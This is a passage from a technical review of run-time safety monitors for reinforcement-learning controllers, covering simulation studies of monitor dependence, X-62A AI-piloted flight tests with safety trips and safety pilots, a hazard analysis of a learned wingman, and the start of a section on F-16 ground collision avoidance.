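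- dependence, where a controller trained with a monitor behaves unsafely without it

### Holding an F-16's airspeed

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) reports a gain in safety and a loss in performance on a narrow flight task, in which a learned controller used the throttle to hold the airspeed of a simulated F-16. The simulation updated only airspeed and engine power and kept the aircraft in straight and level flight. In the basic test, the airspeed had to stay within 5% of its target for the last 10 seconds of a one-minute run.

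Beirami and Islam compared the bare controller with two monitors. The simpler monitor only limits how fast the throttle setting can change. The other predicts the airspeed up to 0.6 seconds ahead and adds an allowance for error, using a method called conformal prediction. They measured the prediction errors on recorded data not used to fit the model, and set the allowance to the value that 70% of the errors stayed below. The monitor then looks for a throttle setting that keeps the whole predicted range within the rule. If there is none, it picks the setting that comes closest.

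In nominal conditions, all three versions met the rule in every run, so the monitors added no safety. They also slowed the response. When the target speed fell from 500 to 450 ft/s, the controller alone settled in 2.3 seconds, compared with 4.7 seconds with the throttle limiter and 6.3 seconds with the predictive monitor.

The hardest test altered the aerodynamic model, capped the throttle, added noise and delay, and changed the target speed mid-run. It also narrowed the permitted band to 2% over the last 5 seconds. Without retraining, the bare controller met this rule in 12 of 20 runs, compared with 15 for the throttle limiter and 19 for the predictive monitor. The improvement from 12 to 19 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 15 and 19 could easily be, so it isn't clear that prediction adds much to a simple limit on throttle movement.

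Beirami and Islam describe the result as a strong probabilistic guarantee. However, the allowance covers only 70% of one-step errors, and only in conditions like those of the calibration data, which the stress test changed. The evidence for the monitor under stress therefore comes from the 20 runs. The rule concerns how well the aircraft holds its speed, so safety and task performance were nearly the same in this test. A rule about terrain could conflict with the mission much more.

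### How dependence develops

A monitor active during training affects what the controller learns. Suppose a spacecraft approaches a docking target under a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

1. The controller proposes full thrust towards the target, which would break the limit.
2. The monitor brakes instead, and the spacecraft gets closer at a safe speed.
3. The training software rewards the progress but credits it to full thrust, the error in reward assignment described for post-shields.
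4. The controller proposes full thrust more often, and the monitor corrects it each time.
5. When someone removes the monitor, the spacecraft accelerates past the limit.

The controller may never have learned to brake, because it never experienced the result of not braking.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) investigated this and related effects by training 880 controllers, ten from different random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, training method and monitor. (An ablation study removes or varies one component at a time to find out what it contributes.) The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They ran each finished controller 100 times with the monitor and 100 times without it.

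They were responding to flaws they found when they tried to replicate published comparisons. Some comparisons gave the monitored controllers easier starting positions, tuned training settings only for the monitored controllers, or made the unmonitored controllers learn to continue after a crash. Removing these differences eliminated almost all the claimed improvements.

The docking monitors enforced a speed limit of about 0.4 m/s at 100 m from the target, falling to 0.24 m/s at 20 m. A docking succeeded if the spacecraft came within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, so a spacecraft could obey the monitor's limit and still fail. The table shows the two-dimensional task with a monitor that simulates the backup and switches to it when necessary. Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from actions chosen by its own current policy.

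| Training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over the limit per run, monitor off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor, no safety penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No monitor, penalty for violations | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Monitor, corrected action recorded | 2% | 0% | 90 |

A large drop in success rate after the monitor is removed, such as the one from 92% to 34%, does not by itself show that training with a monitor caused the problem. Hamilton and colleagues treat such a drop as a sign of dependence, but the success rate of the controllers in the first row, which had never trained with a monitor, also fell by more than half. Penalizing violations gave controllers a reason to learn the speed limit, while those in the first and third rows had little incentive to learn it. The controllers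 in the first row could break the limit without a specific penalty, and those in the third row were prevented from breaking it.

Docking success rates alone can also fail to show that a controller depends on its monitor. In tests of a switching monitor that used a precomputed safe set, the controllers trained without a penalty docked in 85% of runs with the monitor on and 83% with it off. With it off, however, they exceeded the speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps.

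The averages also hide large differences between seeds. Some controllers became dependent on the monitor, while others trained the same way did not. A team that plans to use a particular controller therefore has to test it with the monitor off, preferably in a simulator.

### Penalties for leaning on the monitor

Penalising interventions worked with some monitors but not others. The next table gives the results on the same task, again with PPO.

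| Monitor used in training | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Steps over the limit per run, monitor off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching, precomputed safe set | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| Switching, simulated backup | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Filtering, precomputed safe set | 93% | 80% | 153 |
| Filtering, simulated backup | 95% | 77% | 156 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that switching with a precomputed set is best for training. They reason that a switching monitor intervenes only at the last moment, so the controller explores more on its own, while a filter steers it away from the limit earlier.

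The size of the penalties may matter more. Each step with an intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, so 200 interventions removed only 0.2 in a run with a total reward of about 2. Exceeding the speed limit reduced the reward by at least 0.1 per step, at least 100 times as much. Controllers that relied on a filter also docked sooner, in a little over 500 steps, compared with about 710 for those trained under the switching monitor with a precomputed set.

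A perfect monitor would keep the controller from ever incurring that larger penalty. But the scores suggest that several of the monitors, including the one that seemed best at preventing dependence, let the spacecraft run slightly over the limit. Controllers trained under that monitor without a penalty averaged −22.5 with it on, even though most runs ended in a successful docking. No other term in the reward is large enough to explain such a low score. The monitor may therefore have succeeded partly because it let some violations through. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of penalty size to future work.

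Another remedy, which Könighofer and colleagues use with shields, was to correct the training record by crediting the reward to the action carried out. With PPO, at most 3% of runs in the docking tasks then succeeded, even with the monitor on. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the interventions kept the controllers from exploring other options. PPO is also designed to learn from actions its own policy chose, but the corrected record includes actions the monitor chose. In one test the monitor's average correction to an action reached 12.8, although the thrusters accepted only values from −1 to 1.

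Correcting the record worked better with soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. On the pendulum, the monitor then intervened only about three times in 1,000 runs. We can conclude little about SAC from the docking task, because the SAC controllers rarely docked under any set-up. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward designed for PPO.

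Training without a monitor and penalising violations was the most effective approach overall in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Engineers can still fit a monitor before the controller goes into service. If training has to be safe throughout, as on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend training with a monitor and penalising the controller each time the monitor intervenes.

Dependence on the monitor can add risk even if the monitor stays on permanently. Suppose a controller makes a dangerous mistake on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor fails independently on one flight in 1,000. Both happen on one flight in a million. A dependent controller needs the monitor on every flight, so the risk rises to one in 1,000.

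### A monitor that did all the flying

The filter with a simulated backup caused the largest loss of performance in the study, in three-dimensional docking. Controllers trained without a monitor but with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of runs when no monitor was on, and exceeded the speed limit on only about one step per run. With this filter on, they docked in 3% of runs, and the filter intervened at every step.

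Most of those interventions were probably false alarms, since the same controllers rarely broke the limit when they flew without this filter. Three groups of controllers trained in different ways under the filter had identical average scores and run lengths when it was on, so the filter was evidently determining the whole flight, whatever the controllers proposed.

Hamilton and colleagues note that training failed to improve under this filter but do not explain why the filter intervened constantly. It may have been badly tuned, so the result is not a fair measure of filters in general. In the same task, the controllers trained without a monitor docked 88% of the time under a filter that used a precomputed safe set.

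### Choosing when to act

In the docking task, a bad monitor could ruin a good controller's performance. *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where a monitor helped a controller learn to perform better. The controllers in that study balanced a pendulum or a pole on a cart, or kept a quadrotor hovering.

Each controller chose a command and how long to hold it before the next update. For the pendulum, it could hold a command for 0.05 to 0.40 seconds. Longer intervals need less sensing, computing and communication, so performance here means the average time between updates. Holding a command for too long lets the pendulum fall.

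The monitor predicts the tilt at the end of the chosen interval:

predicted tilt = *θ* + *τω* + ½*τ*²*a*,

where *θ* is the present tilt, *ω* its rate of change, *a* its predicted acceleration and *τ* the interval. If the prediction exceeds 8.6° for the pendulum, the monitor substitutes a command from a conventional feedback controller and holds it for the shortest interval.

For example, suppose the pendulum leans by 3°, is falling at 10° per second and receives no torque. Its angular acceleration is then about 45° per second squared. Over 0.40 seconds the predicted tilt is 3 + 4 + 3.6, or 10.6°, so the monitor intervenes. Over 0.05 seconds the predicted tilt is about 3.6°, so the monitor allows the controller to apply no torque.

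The table compares average update intervals for three ways of training. In the last column, the controller received a penalty whenever the same prediction exceeded its limit, but nothing overrode its action. The training software adjusted the size of the penalty.

| Task | Monitor and penalty | Neither | Adaptive penalty only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
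| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

Removing the monitor and its penalty shortened the intervals by 21% to 46%. It also doubled the cart's accumulated position error and tripled the quadrotor's. Haroon and colleagues argue that the monitor lets a controller commit to long intervals in training without having to guard against failure.

This test compares controllers trained with and without a monitor. It doesn't measure how much a controller depends on its monitor, which would require training the controller with the monitor and then switching the monitor off. The test also removes the override and the penalty together. The last column suggests that a penalty alone is a poor substitute for the monitor, although that penalty worked differently from the one used with the monitor. The quadrotor trained with only the penalty spent 35% of its time steps beyond the tilt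 limit.

Haroon and colleagues list zero such violations for the monitored controllers "by construction", but their proof shows only that, in a linear model, a combined measure of error does not grow under the backup. They acknowledge that an individual angle may still increase temporarily.

The figures in the table also come from the best version saved during training. By the end of training, the monitored quadrotor controllers averaged only 0.151 seconds between updates, and the monitor intervened on 12% of steps, compared with 2% for the saved versions. These averages cover three seeds, so they are less certain than averages over ten.

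A quadrotor flying in three dimensions was an exception. Without the monitor and penalty, its average interval was slightly longer (0.310 seconds instead of 0.302), but its accumulated roll error nearly doubled. The trained controller never triggered the monitor in the main tests, which was fortunate because the proof did not hold for the backup on this vehicle. When the backup flew alone, it kept the quadrotor in the air, but its accumulated roll rate was 38 times the learned controller's.

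The two studies also had conflicting results on training methods. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more than SAC from training with a monitor. On Haroon and colleagues' pendulum, PPO either settled on very short intervals or repeatedly triggered the monitor, in one case on about 80% of steps, while SAC reached long intervals with no interventions. The reward and the task may matter as much as the method, so neither result is a reliable guide to choosing a method for a new vehicle.

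### Why the monitor fired on 80.6% of steps

In one pendulum test, Haroon and colleagues fixed the update interval at 0.40 seconds and let the controller learn only the torque. The monitor intervened on 80.6% of steps. A small lean can grow nearly fivefold in 0.40 seconds, and since the controller could no longer choose a quicker update when the pendulum began to fall, the monitor had to do so.

Each intervention shortened the interval to 0.05 seconds. The average interval was therefore

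0.806 × 0.05 + 0.194 × 0.40 ≈ 0.118 seconds,

which matches the reported value. The controller that could choose its own intervals averaged 0.396 seconds and triggered no interventions. The high rate in the fixed version came from a design that left the controller no safe way to respond.

The backup was in control for 80.6% of the steps but only about 34% of the time, because its steps were short. They account for 0.806 × 0.05, or 0.040, of every 0.118 seconds.

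Changes in the vehicle also made the monitor intervene more often. With a pendulum 30% lighter than in training, the intervention rate rose from zero to 30%, and the average interval fell to 0.246 seconds. Every run still finished safely. Training with randomly varied masses brought the rate for the lighter pendulum back to zero, with little loss of performance at the normal mass. The monitor had been compensating for a gap in the training, which was visible in the intervention rate before anything failed.

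A constant unwanted torque of a quarter of the available maximum raised the rate to 89%. The pendulum stayed up, but mostly under the backup's control, and the average interval was only 0.079 seconds.

### Computing time and the absent operator

Zubyk's evaluation measures computing overhead and lost performance, using mission success for the latter. The table shows how the other studies measured each of the four drawbacks. A dash means the study did not measure that drawback.

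| Study | Lost performance | Time under the backup | Computing delay | Dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beirami and Islam | Settling time | — | Total added time | — |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Docking success and reward | Interventions per run | — | Runs with the monitor on and off |
| Haroon and colleagues | Update interval and accumulated error | Share of steps | — | — |

The evidence is weakest on computing delay. Beirami and Islam call the added time negligible, at less than two seconds end to end, but they attribute this mainly to the small number of variables and warn that larger systems may need much more time. The end-to-end total also does not show the longest delay for a single command, which determines whether the controller ever misses an update.

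None of the studies in the table included an operator, so they provide no evidence about whether people would notice an intervention, understand it or take over in time. If each intervention in the fixed-interval pendulum test had triggered an alert, an operator would have received about seven alerts a second. A display of the intervention rate would be easier to follow, and a sudden rise could be a sign that the vehicle no longer behaves as it did in training.

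## Learned agents flying the X-62A: safety trips and the safety pilot

In the simulations above, nobody could get hurt and no operator had to respond. Since December 2022, artificial-intelligence software has controlled real flights of the X-62A with people in the cockpit. A human pilot flew the same aircraft in the Guardrails tests. The Air Force calls the software controllers agents. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how one contractor trained its agents by reinforcement learning, in millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents.

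On the X-62A flights, an automatic system disengages the agent near certain limits, and a safety pilot can take over at any time.

### From a limit to a handover

The automatic system is older than the agents. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, it proved itself in the late 1990s, and the Air Force left it unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft's computers in 2022. It monitors more than 200 limits. When it intervenes, which engineers call a safety trip, the sequence is:

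1. The aircraft approaches one of the limits.
2. The system disengages the experimental controller.
3. The system stabilises the aircraft.
4. The safety pilot receives control.

Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force Test Pilot School, was a safety pilot for the programme that ran the first dogfights. He told The Air Current that after a trip "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly get better. He called this "disconcerting", but said that the trips protect the aircraft very well.

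One likely reason is that disengaging the agent ends its command but doesn't immediately stop the aircraft's motion. Suppose, using invented figures, that the aircraft is rolling at 100° per second when the trip occurs, and the system slows the roll by 200° per second every second. The aircraft rolls another 25° in the half second before the roll stops, and the pilot sees the bank getting worse. A pilot who reacted at once might overcorrect.

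*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) lists variables that a safety trip system may monitor, including the positions and movement rates of the control surfaces, angle of attack, sideslip, load factor, airspeed and roll rate. The limits are tighter than what the F-16 can handle, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. After a trip, the aircraft also handles like an ordinary F-16 again.

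That room is necessary because the system, as Hobbs and colleagues describe it, compares measurements with limits and does not predict the effect of the agent's next command. If the airframe can take 9 g and the trip is set at 7 g, a load rising by 4 g per second will reach 8 g during a quarter-second delay. The gap between the two limits serves the same purpose as Guardrails' simulation of its backup turn. A wider gap makes the trips safer but stops more manoeuvres that the aircraft could have completed.

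A trip is a latching intervention, since a human flies the aircraft afterwards and the agent doesn't resume by itself. That would be a serious drawback if a small excursion caused a trip on a delivery flight, but on a test flight it means losing only one test point, and it lets engineers fly software they don't yet trust. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the design of the trip system was key to speeding up the tests. He said his team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems.

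Gray said that every one of these tests was rated "low risk", meaning no riskier than a normal F-16 flight. In *The AI Test Force*, Prince quotes a stronger claim from Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, that the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk", even with immature software that may perform poorly. His claim is plausible for the risks of overstressing the aircraft or losing control of it, but the variables that Hobbs and colleagues list do not include the distance to another aircraft. Protection against a collision in a dogfight must therefore come at least partly from the agent's training, the rules of the exercise and the pilots.

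### The flights since December 2022

The first campaign avoided that hazard by using simulated opponents. Between 1 and 16 December 2022, agents from two programmes made 12 flights. The Air Force Research Laboratory's agents practised combat beyond visual range, and agents from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, practised dogfighting. Engineers could switch between the two programmes' agents in minutes. Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme, said the team had no major issues but found some differences from the simulations (DARPA, 2023).

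In September 2023 the DARPA programme moved on to dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team progressed from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The safety pilots could disengage the agent independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

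Other official statements are equally favourable and no more detailed. A Pentagon update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) credits the team with new ways to train and test agents for compliance with flight limits, collision avoidance and combat training rules. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that a DARPA video claims the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Hefron would not tell reporters how the first dogfights ended because the outcomes were classified.

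In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its agent had flown more than 100 missile-evasion test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that the scenario required manoeuvring at the limits of the X-62A's flight envelope, where one would expect the most safety trips. The team also tried out algorithms that assess how closely an agent's performance in real flight matches its performance in simulation. These algorithms have a similar purpose to Fulton and Platzer's model monitor, which checks whether the vehicle moves as predicted, but the announcement included no results from them.

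In April 2026 an agent flew 27 intercepts of a live T-38 jet in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, but this agent followed its target with an onboard infrared sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful but does not say how many the agent attempted, so its success rate is unknown. The company also does not say how it trained the agent. It probably used simulation, since it credits the same Supermassive software that it used to train the missile-evasion agent.

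A live sensor adds errors that the safety trips may not catch. An agent that tracks the wrong aircraft, or loses its target and follows a stale estimate, can fly smoothly to the wrong place at a moderate load factor. It would stay within limits on angle of attack and control-surface movement, but it might breach a geofence or a minimum distance from other aircraft.

In a parallel programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the Test Pilot School tested limits of roughly this kind, the user-set safety rules mentioned earlier. Safety trips, unlike these rules, change little from one flight to the next. The sources differ on what the rules supervised. Kohler lists the rules and a third-party autonomous agent as separate items in the programme, while DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that the team integrated the agent to evaluate the rules.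 If DefenseScoop is right, the programme put an autonomous agent under such limits in flight, which the Guardrails tests had not done. Neither account specifies the limits or reports how often the rules intervened.

### The pilot's switch and the automatic trip

Kohler stated that pilots never used the safety switch, but automatic safety trips may still have interrupted the agents. A safety pilot chooses to disengage an agent, while a trip happens automatically, so a flight can include several trips and no use of the switch. Frequent trips would tend to reduce the number of pilot disengagements, because the system would often act before the pilot did.

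None of these accounts gives the number of automatic trips in any campaign. Gray's description of a trip doesn't show whether any occurred with an agent in control. He may have been recalling earlier work, since the Test Pilot School has used the aircraft for more than two decades.

Without those numbers, nobody outside the programmes can calculate the false-alarm rate or the rate of missed unsafe actions. A count of trips would not be enough without the hours or test points flown and a judgement on whether each trip was necessary. Many trips could be false alarms by design, since the limits lie well inside what the F-16 can withstand. Calculating the miss rate would require a record of every time the aircraft went past a limit and the system failed to act.

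The record of zero pilot disengagements is also weaker evidence than it seems. Kohler's figure of 21 flights covers the whole programme, and he does not say how many included dogfights. Even if all 21 did, and each had the same independent chance of a disengagement, zero disengagements would be consistent with a chance of up to 13% per flight at 95% confidence.

The teams could also interrupt a fight under "knock-it-off" criteria, named after the call that stops an air-combat exercise. Shield AI says these included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and at least 1,000 feet between aircraft. The company wanted "near-zero safety violations", but doesn't report how many there were. In KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic*, an Associated Press reporter describes a flight in May 2024 on which the two aircraft raced within 1,000 feet of each other. That would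 breach the separation rule if the distance were exact, but the reporter's round number may be an approximation.

Such distances leave a pilot very little time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the gap between the aircraft shrank by 1,760 feet every second and would go from 2,000 feet to 1,000 in less than 0.6 seconds. A pilot who takes a second to react would have to decide while the aircraft were still at least 2,760 feet apart, and the aircraft would then need more time to turn. The safety pilot therefore has to judge early whether a pass is going wrong, without waiting for a limit, which could lead a careful pilot to stop some passes that would have been safe.

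Pilots also influenced the agents through feedback, which would not appear in a count of trips or disengagements. Shield AI reports that on early flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot and suggested a rule that tied its closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the agent's training, and the company says that precision and safety improved at once, though it gives no measurements.

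### Three layers around a learned wingman

The Air Force Research Laboratory had earlier studied how to combine a learned controller, a filter, the safety trips and a pilot in one aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of "Have Leash", a hypothetical flight test, so their paper reports no flight results.

In the plan, a human pilot flies the lead aircraft. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies the wingman, either the X-62A or a specially equipped Learjet, from a safe distance into formation with the lead. A safety pilot and a test engineer are on board the wingman. The engineer activates the network for each test point, and the safety pilot flies the aircraft between test points.

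| Layer | What it monitors | How it intervenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter | Distance to the lead aircraft and to the geofence | Changes the network's command to the nearest safe one |
| Envelope monitor (the safety trips) | Angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed and similar limits | Disengages the network and the filter, and gives the pilot control |
| Safety pilot | Everything visible from the cockpit, including separation and the geofence | Takes control at any time |

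The network sends its proposed pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the filter, which solves the kind of optimisation problem described for the F-16. The filter's output goes to a selector, which passes either the filtered commands or the pilot's to the aircraft. The envelope monitor determines which commands the selector passes.

The safety layers can interfere with each other. If the network flies too close to the lead aircraft, the filter may respond with a turn hard enough to exceed an envelope limit. The monitor then disengages both the filter and the network, and the pilot has to take over in the middle of avoiding a collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside the geofence without exceeding any envelope limit.

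They do not say how large the buffer between the two sets of limits should be. Given the small load-factor overshoots in the Guardrails flights, a filter that can command 5.9 g would probably cause trips through overshoot alone if the trip is set at 6 g. A filter capped at 5 g would rarely do so, but it would have to begin each avoiding turn slightly earlier.

If the filter cannot find a safe command, it has to alert the pilot. This is a bad time to take over, but the pilot may still be able to keep the aircraft safe, because the filter was limited to the restricted envelope and the pilot can use the F-16's full performance.

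Molnar and colleagues later simulated part of this arrangement by putting their collision-avoidance and geofence filter over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They used a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. The simulation shows how a filter and a learned controller work together on this aircraft, but testing the handover requires a pilot.

### From accidents to limits

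Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis to decide what each layer should enforce. This method looks for dangerous commands and missing information as well as broken parts. The analyst lists the unacceptable losses, then the hazards that could cause them, and then restates each hazard as a constraint that rules it out. Their five losses are injury or death, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure.

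| Hazard | Losses it could cause | Constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too close to another aircraft or terrain | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Keep a minimum separation |
| Loss of control | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Maintain control |
| Leaving the permitted airspace | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage, airspace violation | Stay inside |
| Excessively aggressive manoeuvre | Injury, ground damage, aircraft damage | Stay within the limits of the pilot and the structure |
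| Flight data lost | Mission failure | Store data until someone retrieves it |
| Planned operations not carried out | Mission failure | Carry them out |

A constraint then needs a quantity that a computer can check. For separation from the lead, the safety function is

*h* = √(Δ*E*² + Δ*N*² + Δ*U*²) − *ρ*,

where Δ*E*, Δ*N* and Δ*U* are the distances between the aircraft to the east, to the north and vertically, and *ρ* is the minimum separation. As with the altitude floor, this is not enough to define the safe set, so the filter needs a second function that also takes the closing speed into account.

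The method gives each limit a documented reason, but the value of *ρ* has to be worked out separately from the braking and turning performance of the aircraft, the errors in both position reports and the delay between them. The plan makes this easier by having the lead fly pre-planned manoeuvres in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby except perhaps a photo aircraft at a safe distance. A value worked out for these conditions would not be safe in a dogfight, where the other pilot can turn towards the agent.

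Hobbs and colleagues treat mission failure as a loss, so an unnecessary intervention, which can end a test point, counts as a hazard alongside a missed one. Their rationale is partly about safety, because a failed test means another flight and more risk for the crew. They therefore require the filter to activate only when necessary.

### The limits left to the pilot

Some conditions are undesirable but become dangerous only if they last. Crossing the lead aircraft's jet wash for a moment may be harmless, but staying in it can wear out the aircraft or make it lose control. A hard limit on entering the wash would interrupt too many safe flights. Hobbs and colleagues call such conditions soft safety constraints, use them to shape the network's training, and assign the safety pilot to watch them in flight.

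| Soft limit | When it applies | What the wingman should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tail-to-nose separation | Within 500 ft horizontally | Keep its nose at least 50 ft behind the lead's tail |
| Altitude | Within 500 ft horizontally | Stay at or below the lead |
| Smooth flight | Between 100 and 300 ft | Close at less than 10 ft/s and avoid abrupt, high-g manoeuvres |
| Jet wash | At all times | Stay 50 ft away from the lead's path over the past 60 seconds |

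The first of these depends on angle as well as distance. If *d* is the horizontal distance between the aircraft's reference points and *θ* is the wingman's angle from directly behind the lead, the separation is

*d* · cos *θ* − (distance from the lead's reference point to its tail) − (distance from the wingman's reference point to its nose).

If each of the last two distances is 25 feet, a wingman 120 feet away and 30° off the tail has a separation of about 54 feet, which meets the limit. If the wingman drifts out to 45° at the same distance, the separation falls to about 35 feet. The wingman is still 120 feet from the lead's reference point, so a filter that enforced only a minimum distance would not intervene.

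The altitude rule exists for the safety pilot, who can keep the lead in sight more easily from below. The pilot is the last layer of monitoring and can't judge when to take over without seeing the other aircraft. The limit on closing speed also gives the pilot more time to react. At 10 feet per second, the wingman takes 20 seconds to go from 300 feet to 100, but at 40 feet per second it takes only five.

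The filter also needs less distance to stop a slow approach. If the wingman can slow down by 5 feet per second every second (an invented figure), it needs 250 feet to cancel a closing speed of 50 feet per second, but only 10 feet to cancel 10. A controller that has learned to stay within the soft limit should therefore rarely trigger the hard one. Shield AI's pilots recommended the same kind of restraint after flying with the company's agent.

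The pilot judges when a soft violation has lasted too long. Hobbs and colleagues require the crew to tell the pilot that the filter does not protect against these violations. Otherwise, a pilot who sees the filter marked as active might assume that it also keeps the aircraft out of jet wash, when the filter could steer the aircraft into jet wash while avoiding something else.

### When the monitor, display or handover fails

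In the second half of the method, the analyst takes each command or report sent between the components and considers what would happen if it came in the wrong situation, failed to come, came too early or too late, or lasted too long or ended too soon. Any case that would be dangerous is called an unsafe control action, and each one leads to at least one requirement.

Measurement noise near a limit can trip the envelope monitor, which then switches control to the pilot even though the aircraft has violated nothing. Hobbs and colleagues require that the network be trained, and the filter designed, to stay within the limits even with noise. Flying further from a limit makes false trips much rarer. Suppose load-factor readings have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 g, the monitor trips at 6 g, and the system takes ten independent readings a second. A network that holds 5.8 g would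 cause a false trip after about four seconds on average, and one that holds 5.5 g after about four days. Requiring several high readings in a row would also reduce false trips, but the monitor would respond slightly later to real violations.

If the display wrongly reports that control has switched to the pilot, the pilot may grab the controls during a test that was going well. If it fails to report a real switch, the pilot may not know that the aircraft needs flying, and the aircraft could begin to lose control. The monitor is required to report its status correctly, and the crew must follow a contingency plan if they can't fix an error. This requirement doesn't explain how a pilot would discover that the display was wrong. The selector separately reports whose commands it is using, so a display that compared this report with the monitor's could warn the pilot when the two disagree.

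In this design, the pilot's request for control passes through the envelope monitor, so a fault in the monitor could block both the automatic trip and the manual one. Hobbs and colleagues require the monitor to inform the pilot of any fault and to switch to pilot control by default. The selector must do the same if it develops a fault or receives nothing from the filter. A broken component then tends to cause a false alarm instead of a missed unsafe action, which is preferable when a competent pilot is ready to fly.

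The safety pilot may take over too late if he is distracted or loses sight of the lead. The test must end if either lasts too long, but distracted people often don't realise that they are distracted. The safeguard against impairment also relies on the pilot's own judgement. The analysis lists loss of consciousness under high g-forces as a form of impairment, and it asks pilots to assess their own health before the flight and end the test early if they suspect a problem. A violent manoeuvre by the network could both cause a safety trip and incapacitate the pilot who is supposed to take control. A second pilot, or a backup that can fly a complete recovery, would cover this case better than relying on the pilot to judge his own condition.

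A safety pilot can also take over too early, by not knowing the limits well enough to recognise that the aircraft is still safe. The remedy is to brief pilots on the filter's and monitor's limits before every test. Experiments with drone operators have measured how alarms affect such decisions, but the published accounts of the X-62A give no reaction times for its safety pilots.

### Setting and measuring the error rates

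Hobbs and colleagues accept that no filter will be perfect and let designers decide the acceptable rates of missed detections and false alarms. They don't specify how often the filter must run or how much noise and delay it must tolerate, and they describe their requirements as early work in progress.

The plan includes several features that would help measure those rates. Some tests would replace the network with a scripted controller, which can deliberately fly toward a limit and produce many more unsafe commands per hour than a well-trained network. The lead aircraft could also be simulated while the wingman is real. If the filter then missed an unsafe command, the wingman's position would overlap with the simulated aircraft's, and engineers could count these overlaps without putting anyone in danger.

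An earlier test on the same aircraft, Have Raider, avoided the difficulty of judging, after an intervention, whether it was a false alarm. A conventional controller flew the formation manoeuvre, and the human safety pilot was responsible for avoiding collisions. An automatic air-collision avoidance system ran alongside but only recorded when it would have acted. If the aircraft stayed safely clear after a recorded activation and the pilot did not intervene, engineers can tell that the activation would have been a false alarm. The same approach would work for a learned controller, as long as another layer could prevent a collision.

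The Have Leash plan also called for flying two kinds of network, one trained with the filter and one trained without it. These flights would use a full-size aircraft to study the question Hamilton and colleagues raised about dependence on a filter. The filter would stay on for both networks, and a recorder would store its inputs and outputs so engineers could see which network needed more correction.

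## Automatic ground collision avoidance: unwanted activations in service

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on ordinary F-16s, has a much fuller public record than the X-62A's safety trips. It entered service in 2014 and supervises human pilots, not learned controllers. When an F-16 is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

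In controlled flight into terrain, a pilot who is disoriented, distracted, overloaded or unconscious flies a working aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to this kind of accident.

### From a terrain map to a 5 g pull

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of the terrain. Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe what the software then does throughout the flight:

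1. It places the aircraft on the map, using navigation data.
2. It predicts the aircraft's path, on the assumption that an automatic recovery starts now.
3. It draws a profile of the highest ground ahead.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If the two touch, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g. Control returns to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

Like Guardrails, Auto GCAS predicts its own recovery, but it leaves the pilot's commands unchanged until the last moment and then takes over, rather than blending commands. The pilot can still override the recovery or pull harder than 5 g.

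Earlier systems measured danger by height above the ground, but no single threshold works for every dive. The table applies the pull-out formula from the Guardrails section to an aircraft flying at a constant 250 m/s with its wings already level. The third column gives the height lost in the 1.5 seconds before the pull begins.

| Dive angle | Height lost in a 5 g pull-out | Height lost in the 1.5 s before it | Total |
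| --- | --- | --- | --- |
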